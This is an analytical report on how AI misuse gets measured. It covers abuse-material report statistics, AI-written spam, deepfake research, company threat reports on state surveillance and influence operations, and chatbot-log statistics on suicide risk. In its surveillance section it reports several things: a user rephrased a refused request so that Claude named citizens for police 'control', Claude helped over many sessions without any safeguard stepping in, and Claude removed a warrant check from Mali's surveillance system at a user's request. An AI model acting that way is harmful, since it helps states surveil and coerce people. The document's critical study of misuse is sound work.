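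The confusion began with the reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that the form has one checkbox labelled "Generative AI", which companies tick for anything from a picture that a user made to an old photograph in training data. The head of the CyberTipline said in an interview in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that Amazon gave "very little to almost no information" about where its material came from. In July 2025 the New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, and none of those concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn found the same misreading in a press release for a Senate bill, and the error lasted until Bloomberg investigated six months later.

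NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 reports as follows.

| AI-related reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that companies found in other training data | over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Users uploading images with text prompts to try to make it | over 30,000 |
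| Users altering abuse files with AI, no prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | over 133,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, nearly five times the 2024 total. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. If those reports also had the AI box ticked, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold. Both multiples are far below the 22-fold rise in the headline totals.

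Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there were very few reports of AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, suggests that this was somewhat overstated, because it lists 145,000 reports of users altering abuse files. Companies also overlook AI-generated material on their own services. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports flagged just over 11,000. The companies' labels therefore greatly understate the amount of AI-generated imagery, even though the hotline's headline figure greatly overstates it.

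### Detecting AI in spam

Spam is easy to collect, but an email doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote it. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, trained detectors to recognise AI-written text in unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Columbia Engineering, the detectors classified 51% of spam from April 2025 as AI-written. Okeke (2025) reports that the figure was 14% for business email compromise, a targeted fraud in which the sender typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment.

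To measure the error, the team assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* explains. Any such email that a detector flags is a false positive. A detector also misses some AI-written emails, and both errors affect the estimate:

*true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)*

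Suppose a detector flags 51% of emails and has a hypothetical false-positive rate of 5%. The true share of AI-written emails would be 48% if the detector catches all of them, and 61% if it catches only 80%. Moderate errors therefore would not overturn the finding that AI writes a large part of spam. They matter more for rare uses, because a detector with the same false-positive rate would flag 5% of emails even if AI had written none.

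A detector's false-positive rate is easier to establish than its detection rate, because researchers have plenty of old spam written by humans but no collection of recent spam whose authorship they know. They can test the detector on emails they generate themselves, but spammers may use other models and instructions. The old emails are also an imperfect test for false positives, since human spammers may write differently now.

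*Beyond speculation* (2025) shows how much estimates of machine-generated text can depend on the detector. The researchers ran two detectors on about 25,000 social media texts a year from a disinformation dataset. For 2023, one gave an average score of 0.05 and the other 0.36, where 1 means certainly machine-generated. The second had already given 0.27 for 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Both averages rose over time, so the detectors differed on the level but not on the direction of change. Using only the most confident predictions, the researchers estimated that at least 1.7% of the 2023 texts were machine-generated.

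The 51% of spam classed as AI-generated may also include scams that a person wrote and a chatbot only corrected. Columbia Engineering quotes the spam study's lead author as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, for instance by removing typos. The emails came from Barracuda, so they presumably include few that its filters missed. If AI helps emails get past filters, its share of the spam that people read could be higher than 51%.

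The figure is more than a year and a half old. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so AI's share has probably grown, and older detectors have probably become worse at spotting AI-written text. For scam text messages, there isn't even an outdated figure. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply, just as chatbots became widely available, but it couldn't distinguish AI-written messages from human ones.

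A news-based catalogue shows none of this volume. The OECD's monitor lists the spam study as a single entry, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), and the entry's AI-written summary also applies the 51% figure to malicious emails in general.

### Whether undercounting strengthens the case

Researchers have mostly built deepfake detectors for material that is easy to see. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, May 2026) classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) dealt with face-swap and talking-head videos of public figures and 111 with fake audio. One dealt with sexual deepfakes of private people and another with fakes that spread through messaging apps.

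Raza then compared this with evidence of harm from fraud complaints, the IWF, the AI Incident Database, victim surveys and well-known cases. The harm was concentrated in sexual deepfakes of private people and in voice-clone fraud, often in closed channels. In South Korea in 2024, for instance, sexual deepfakes circulated in encrypted group chats and affected more than 500 schools. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video had decided a national election.

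The 71% is approximate. A program sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, and nobody checked the results against a hand-labelled sample. It also counted work based on the standard face-swap datasets as public-figure research, even where the faces belonged to paid actors. The count includes few papers from security conferences, where more work on private victims may appear. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a ratio of 276 papers to one.

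Raza concedes that the harm data are incomplete but argues that this strengthens the conclusion, because the undercounted harms are the ones researchers have neglected. This argument is sound as far as proportions are concerned. For example, if a record contains 300 deepfakes of private people and 100 of politicians, but captures 5% of the first kind and 50% of the second, the true numbers are 6,000 and 200. The real ratio is then 30 to 1 instead of 3 to 1.

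But the argument needs a recorded ratio to start from, and Raza doesn't have one. The evidence on private victims consists of files, complaints and people harmed, whereas a political video counts only if it changed an election. By that standard, the Spanish party's video of Begoña Gómez would not count, despite its nearly 2 million views. When the AI Incident Database's editors searched Kosovo's local press, they found that political deepfakes can be undercounted too.

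The IWF's figures are also a poor measure of what Raza calls "peer-generated" imagery, such as pictures that pupils make of classmates. The IWF doesn't sort its totals by who made the material, and its analysts say many files were made by people with powerful hardware, using techniques that take months to master.

Raza contrasts a steady rise in papers on public figures with the 260-fold rise in abuse videos. The 260-fold figure overstates the true growth if hotlines found a larger share of the videos in 2025 than in 2024, so undercounting doesn't support Raza's claim about growth either.

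The Grok images support Raza better because the same sampling method covered celebrities and everyone else. Bouchaud found public figures in only 6% of the pictures and concluded that the rest probably showed mostly ordinary users and minor influencers. The sample came from a public network, where fakes of famous people should be more common than elsewhere.

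## Misuse cases that AI companies find in their own accounts

Companies that run commercial chatbots can search their own logs for misuse that nobody can sample from the open internet, such as the writing of surveillance dossiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ investigators who look for spies, propagandists and criminals among their users, and both publish some of the cases. These threat reports are the most detailed public evidence of private misuse, but they cover only a small selection of it, because cases drop out at every step between the first suspicious request and the published report.

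### From a flagged account to a published case

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that automated safeguards and Anthropic's own investigators identified the hackers' accounts that the company banned. A rival company can also draw attention to an account, as OpenAI did in the case of the Kenyan tweets.

Users whose requests look ordinary may never attract attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. A request to translate a message from Arabic looks the same whether an aid worker or a spy sends it. Detection also depends on where investigators are already looking. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites, many of whose stories favoured the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo, because it was already investigating influence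 operations in the region. In a region that nobody was studying, a similar network would have had to trip an automated safeguard to be found.

Investigators then look for other accounts run by the same people. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. In other cases the clue was shared infrastructure, such as an internet relay used by two sets of users. Someone who keeps accounts carefully apart will look like several unrelated small users. The logs can also lead investigators to the wrong person. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the hacking group ShinyHunters stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks, presumably under the key owner's name.

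Investigators often rely on what users type to work out who they are. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so a group of Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, but they repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. One of the users behind the dossiers on religious figures disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Investigators have much less evidence when users don't reveal such details, so discreet users are probably under-represented among the cases with a named culprit.

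The next step is to look for evidence outside the company, which is far easier for propaganda than for spying. Anthropic matched text from Claude word for word with a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, and traced another text to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. For its propaganda cases, it also published the names of fake sites and accounts, which anyone can look up. For the dossiers on religious figures, it could offer only categories of target, features of the templates and typical security-service vocabulary. An outsider would need one of the dossiers to check those details.

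After a company bans a user, it usually can't see what that user does next. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to come back with new accounts and has built detectors for that. If the operator moves to another company's model instead, Anthropic's records will look much the same as if the fake news had stopped.

Finally, the company decides what to publish. Anthropic's report, released on 10 September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some cases became public about nine months after the company disrupted them. The cases fall into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. (Distillation means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities, which mainly harms Anthropic itself.) Anthropic says that the cases "aren't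 typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

This choice affects how much space each misuse gets. According to the table of contents, influence operations take up 40 pages, cyber operations 37 and surveillance 30, while scams and fraud get four. In the MIT tracker of press-based incidents, by contrast, most misuse falls in the category that includes fraud and scams. Fraud could be common on Claude and still get few pages, because online fraud is an old crime that seldom counts as novel. An intelligence office that has replaced its analysts with a chatbot does count as novel. A company's full logs could in principle show which misuse is more common, but the published cases can't, because Anthropic did not choose them to be representative.

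### Surveillance cases from China, Iran and Mali

The surveillance chapter covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July 2026. The operators were state-aligned organisations, state contractors, and commercial spyware vendors. A man who uses Claude to profile his former wife belongs to none of these groups, so the absence of such men from the chapter isn't evidence that they are rare. Nearly all the operators targeted communities that their governments have long pursued. Security services can be expected to target these communities, but investigators may also find such operations more easily because they know which names to look for.

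A single case can involve a lot of activity. Anthropic says that the Chinese intelligence unit behind the dossiers on religious figures used to have many teams of analysts and is now one office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic could read the dossier templates, but it does not report that anyone later pressured a target.

Another Chinese operation used Claude to approach people directly. Its operator, who knew no Arabic, wanted informants in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters in the new Syrian army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The operator had used separate software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude helped turn these into profiles showing who was short of money and who still had family in Xinjiang. The operator then attempted recruitment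 over several days, offering to pay for reports on the fighters. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

Anthropic could follow this operation unusually closely because the conversations ran through its own model. It still only suspects that the results went to a case officer, and it judges with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. It describes the recruitment as an attempt and does not say whether anyone took the money.

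Three more sets of users were linked to local police and security bodies in China. One, a police academy student, asked for a report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused at first, but the student rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for what the authorities call "control", which includes coercive questioning and monitoring of their movements. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. If officers later questioned the ten citizens or photographed the marchers, the evidence would be in police files or the victims' memories, not in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic also admits that in one of these cases Claude complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. The company deserves credit for publishing this, since a report meant only as advertising would have left it out.

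Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude's help and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, used Claude to develop surveillance software, including a browser extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected people's identities from social networks. Both units fed data into a central system called Arman, where a person's file contained their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action".

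Anthropic does not report what action the authorities took against anyone in the system. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Counts of the people affected by a surveillance operation are rare, but this one comes from the unit itself, which had reason to look productive. Claude refused the explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of the requests for surveillance software. Such software requests are probably also harder to detect, because code that collects user data for a spy can look much like code that does so for a marketing firm.

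The consultant in Mali also mainly wanted software. He was a single subscriber, probably based in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. The platform he designed, Lakana 360, covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can produce an AI-written dossier on any phone number, identify speakers by voice even when they change SIM cards, and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes the dossiers.

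Anthropic has a detailed record of what the platform was designed to do, but no comparable record of how the intelligence service uses it, because the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. This makes harm plausible, but Anthropic doesn't connect any of those detentions to the platform. The number of SIM cards indicates how many people the service could watch, but it may have investigated far fewer.

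One surveillance case has outside support. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The company linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described an S2T product with similar abilities, based on a brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military. Because the two reports have separate origins, this case is stronger than one that rests on Anthropic's report alone. The brochure also described later stages, such as breaking into targets' devices, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used them against real people before the ban. The project was still a pilot, though the operator had prepared more than 255 fake accounts.

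### Private paperwork behind public propaganda

OpenAI's cases show that even a propaganda campaign may use AI mostly out of public view. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that hid behind invented people and institutions. In the first, Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America, but its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

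The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce campaign material with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). All three news reports depend on OpenAI, which can see only what people do with ChatGPT. The operators may have produced other campaign material with a different company's model.

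The finding still matters for measuring AI propaganda from the outside, because much of what the centre published seems to have been original work by its unwitting employees. Researchers who ran an AI-text detector over it would probably have found little and concluded that AI played almost no part in the campaign. A news database might have recorded the propaganda without listing it as an AI incident.

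Other operations have used AI for similar paperwork. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that posted comments on TikTok, X and other sites and also had ChatGPT write a performance review. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid being identified. The Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report used Claude to draft campaign plans and ministerial documents.

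Such paperwork helps investigators a great deal because the operators explain in writing what they are doing and for whom. Someone who works alone leaves less of an explanation because they have no boss to report to. But operators also exaggerate. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the Russians took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In one report, they claimed to have sent schools in Peru a fake official email telling them to hold events that mentioned the controversial Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. OpenAI could test this claim because it found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but a spy's claim that a dossier had succeeded would be much harder to test.

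The second operation, from Iran, placed nearly 100 articles with roughly a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators had ChatGPT polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. Readers could see every article but were unlikely to notice that the journalist was fake or that AI had been used. OpenAI thinks the work resembled that of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm.

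OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the material spreads. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI has disrupted at Category 5. Anthropic uses the same scale, which was designed for broadcast misuse and can undervalue the private part of an operation. Anthropic put the campaign by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran in Category 2 because the material spread mainly through the group's own channels. The campaign's psychological dossiers don't affect the rating because they were meant to stay private. The campaign therefore scores well below the Iranian articles, which OpenAI rated Category 4.

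### A larger sample of hackers

Collections of case studies are too small and too carefully chosen for statistics. In the study that Mishcon de Reya summarised, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, recording 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

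Because a company may know little about victims, Guru and colleagues add the three parts of each account's score instead of multiplying them. This lets an account score highly even if Anthropic has no evidence of an attack. Multiplying would have given a score of zero to an account that produced working malware but had no known victim. The researchers say the score measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

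The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for such activity that year. Guru and colleagues picked the ones with enough detail to match to the catalogue. This favours people who used Claude heavily over those who asked a few questions and left, so the typical banned hacker probably used fewer techniques than the sample's median of 16. It may also help explain why 80% of the users in the sample worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can leave a long record of commands and files. The number of actors is also uncertain, because Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor. By that method, the Bangladeshi propagandist would have counted as 29 actors.

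They report that the share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, and concede that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to catch and document higher-risk accounts but no more likely to catch and document the others. For example, if it caught and documented 10% of both groups in the first half, then 25% of higher-risk accounts and 10% of the others in the second, the higher-risk share of the sample would go from 33.5% to about 56% with no change in what hackers were doing.

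A jump that large in six months is possible but would be surprising. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which is mild evidence that Anthropic had not started to document accounts much more thoroughly. Part of the rise is therefore probably real. Extending the trend into later years would be unwise, though, because Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to look for the highest-risk users, and future samples may contain more of them for that reason alone. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of hackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is a rising percentage within a selected sample, which can't show whether the total went up.

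The study suggests that the published case studies are unusual. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Most used it for preparation, such as writing malicious programs and making them harder to detect. But in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The study and the report cover periods that only partly overlap, and they measure AI use differently, but someone who read only the case studies would greatly overestimate how often hackers hand an attack over to AI.

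Even the 6.5% is hard to interpret. Hackers may have preferred other tools once they were inside a network, or Claude may have refused to help. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts before their users got that far, which would make late-stage attacks look rarer than hackers intended. Victims' records have the opposite bias, because they begin when an attacker reaches the victim's systems and seldom show the preparation.

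### How one report becomes many sources

Sources on AI-assisted surveillance can appear to agree because they repeat the same company report. The Axios story and Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), for example, both rest on Anthropic's report. Incident databases can repeat company findings too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that promoted a self-described expert community in Israel, and the OECD's monitor then listed the case as *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026). Private misuse that appears in a news-based database may be there because an AI company chose to announce it.

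Academic commentary can also depend on company reports. On 12 October 2026, three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital attacks on civil society, published *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They analysed how governments use AI against exiles and diaspora communities, and urged AI companies to do more to prevent it. Every case they discuss comes from Anthropic's report, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a detailed account of their commentary. Their interpretation is valuable, but it adds no cases to the total.

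Pundyk and colleagues argue that AI reduces the need for linguists, analysts and engineers, that it can turn the information diaspora communities leave online into reports on individuals, and that it lets a small staff oversee largely automated surveillance. They also argue that the output can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants. Anthropic's cases support the first three claims fairly directly, because the logs show people doing such work with Claude. The fourth is mostly about what could happen next, and the researchers note that the report doesn't show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

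Anthropic's report covers only what one company could detect over a short period, and some of its conclusions about who was responsible are tentative. But before it appeared, warnings about AI in transnational repression were mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do, with few concrete cases. One well-documented case is enough to show that a misuse exists and how it works, but showing that it has become more common would take at least two comparable counts. Anthropic has published no count of surveillance accounts.

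Pundyk and colleagues suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may encounter similar operations, but no comparison is possible without standardised reporting. They want companies to disclose such cases, preserve the evidence and warn the communities affected. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, about one a month, but that rate partly reflects how many investigators it assigns to the work.

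Better reporting would still miss anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, as the Malian consultant could have done when he designed Lakana 360.

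## Statistics from private chatbot conversations

AI companies could measure how common a misuse is by counting the conversations in their logs, instead of publishing only the most notable cases. But people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. To count conversations like hers without exposing them, companies use software to read the logs, and they publish only totals.

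The best of these totals cover harm from private use, such as self-harm, rather than misuse. Companies have published much less about users who want help hurting someone else.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find out what people use Claude for. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and writes short answers to set questions, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then groups answers with similar meanings. A model writes a title and description for each group from a few examples, and the tool arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts see each group's title, description and size, but not the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

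Clio also drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how Clio might still leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Another model then reads the descriptions of the remaining groups and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

With that minimum and a sample of 250,000, a behaviour is listed only if it occurs in at least one conversation in 5,000 and the software puts those conversations in the same group. The minimum number of accounts matters more for private misuse. An office that compiles dossiers could hold thousands of conversations with Claude and still be left out of the results because it has only a few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

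When Anthropic uses Clio to look for rule-breaking, it removes the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. It found a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam this way. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for the same thing. Anthropic can therefore see misuse that the privacy safeguards keep out of its research statistics.

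Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics to test Clio. It reproduced the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. But topics are easier to recognise than intentions, and Clio has no data on what users do after a conversation ends.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which a Stanford group, an Oxford group and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote their own questions but received only grouped results. They first tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked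 there produced misleading groups when applied to Claude's users, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the tool can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. The group descriptions also tend to stress the worst examples, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic advises researchers to sort conversations into fixed categories, rather than use the groups, to measure how often a harm occurs.

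Some of the pilot's groups consisted of people seeking help with prohibited activities. Anthropic released most of these, but altered or removed groups that described how users got round its safeguards. Its changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. The pilot left a larger gap by excluding business customers and anyone who connects their own software to Claude, so an organisation that had built Claude into a surveillance system would not have appeared. Privacy testers at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the released data. Anthropic nevertheless plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare uses.

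### False positives when a behaviour is rare

A classifier is a program that decides whether a conversation fits a fixed description, such as "the user mentions a plan for suicide". It can count behaviour that is too rare to form a group, but the rarer the behaviour, the larger the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who fit the description and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those who don't. Among a million users, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 even if only a handful fit the description.

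| True share of users who fit | Users who fit | Correct flags | False flags | Share of users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 9.1% | 99% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,350 | 999 | 0.23% | 57% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.9% |

The same classifier estimates the common behaviour well but gives a figure 100 times too high for the rarest. If the ten people in the bottom row were planning attacks and all gave up, the number of flags would fall only from 1,009 to 1,000. Amazon's scans of training data had the same problem, since nearly all their flags were false positives.

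A company can correct for false flags by having people check a random sample of all flags. Missed cases are harder to estimate. In the bottom row, the classifier misses one user in a million, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about a million unflagged users to find that person, which would intrude on those users' privacy.

Real classifiers both flag harmless content and miss content they should catch. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged job applications, questions about computer security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was.

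### OpenAI's figure of 0.15%

The most widely used statistic of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025, which would make this roughly 1.3 million people a week.

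OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice.

The 0.15% is a weekly share, so it doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same users had such conversations every week, to nearly 8%, if different users had them each week.

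OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate that may change materially, and compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't publish error rates for its detector or explain whether it corrected for them. The 0.15% may be the share of users flagged. If so, and if the detector catches 80% of real cases, the true share is 0.19% with no false positives, but only 0.06% if the detector wrongly flags one user in 1,000. Even 0.06% would be about half a million people a week, so such conversations are numerous at either rate.

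No company appears to have published a newer estimate of the same share for all its users. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), but a rate for teenagers could not replace one for all users. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

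Anthropic has published rates for a different harm, which it calls disempowerment potential. This covers conversations in which Claude's answers could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming, without asking further questions, that the user's partner is manipulative. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. These are shares of conversations, so comparing them with OpenAI's share of users would require knowing how many conversations each user has. The rates are also low enough for small errors to matter. If a classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of a rate of one in 6,000.

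Outsiders can't check any of these figures. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who complains that there is no independent source to corroborate them. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which collects and analyses real conversations to fill the gap. The conversations can show what some users ask, but they would need to be a representative sample to test a rate as low as 0.15%.

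### From a percentage to four million responses

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots mishandled conversations about suicide and self-harm with users in the United States. Their search of the AI Incident Database had found only eight individual cases across 2024 and 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left only one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

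Their alternative starts with the number of users and has five steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users as 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between by assuming steady growth.
2. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States.
3. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave about 34 million American users a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
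4. They assumed that 0.15% of those users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week. Over a year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. They multiplied each month's conversations by the share of responses they thought undesirable, judging from OpenAI's tests. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, after a new model came out, and 8% from October, after OpenAI updated it.

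The result was about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The table below reconstructs the last step. The 2025 breakdown assumes that the number of American users grew by the same amount each month.

| Period | Conversations at risk | Share with an undesired response | Conversations with an undesired response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
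| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The figure of 4 million doesn't show how many harmful events the news databases missed, because it counts chatbot responses, while the individual cases in the databases mostly involve an injury, such as a suicide or an act of self-harm. A response counts as undesired if it falls short of OpenAI's guidelines, whether or not it harmed the user. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which ones fell short. To estimate injuries from the number of undesired responses, researchers would need to know how often such a response contributes to an injury, and nobody has measured that.

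Conversations at risk tripled, but those with an undesired response grew only about 1.7 times. The rate of undesired responses among at-risk conversations therefore fell to about 57% of its former level (1.7/3 ≈ 0.57). Mengesha and colleagues print this calculation with the fraction inverted, as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3/1.7 is about 1.76. Their conclusion that the rate fell is still correct on their figures.

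They are only moderately confident in it. Their simulation allowed for errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the numbers of conversations. The rate fell while exposure rose in 58.6% of the runs, both rose in 9.8%, and 31.6% were too close to classify.

### Whether one company's figures fit the rest

OpenAI measured the 0.15% on its own service in 2025, but the estimate applies it to every chatbot in every week of two years. Early users of ChatGPT may have been less likely to confide in it. If the share in 2024 was 0.10%, only 2.7 million conversations were at risk that year, and 1.6 million of them had an undesired response. The total would then have grown 2.5 times by 2025, rather than 1.7 times.

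Other companies' users may also differ from OpenAI's. Character AI, for example, whose chatbots play characters, is popular with teenagers and tends to agree with its users. By the end of 2025, around 40% of the traffic went to services other than ChatGPT. If users of those services were twice as likely as ChatGPT's to have such conversations, the count for December 2025 would be 40% higher, and if they were half as likely, 20% lower. Either way, the total would still be in the millions.

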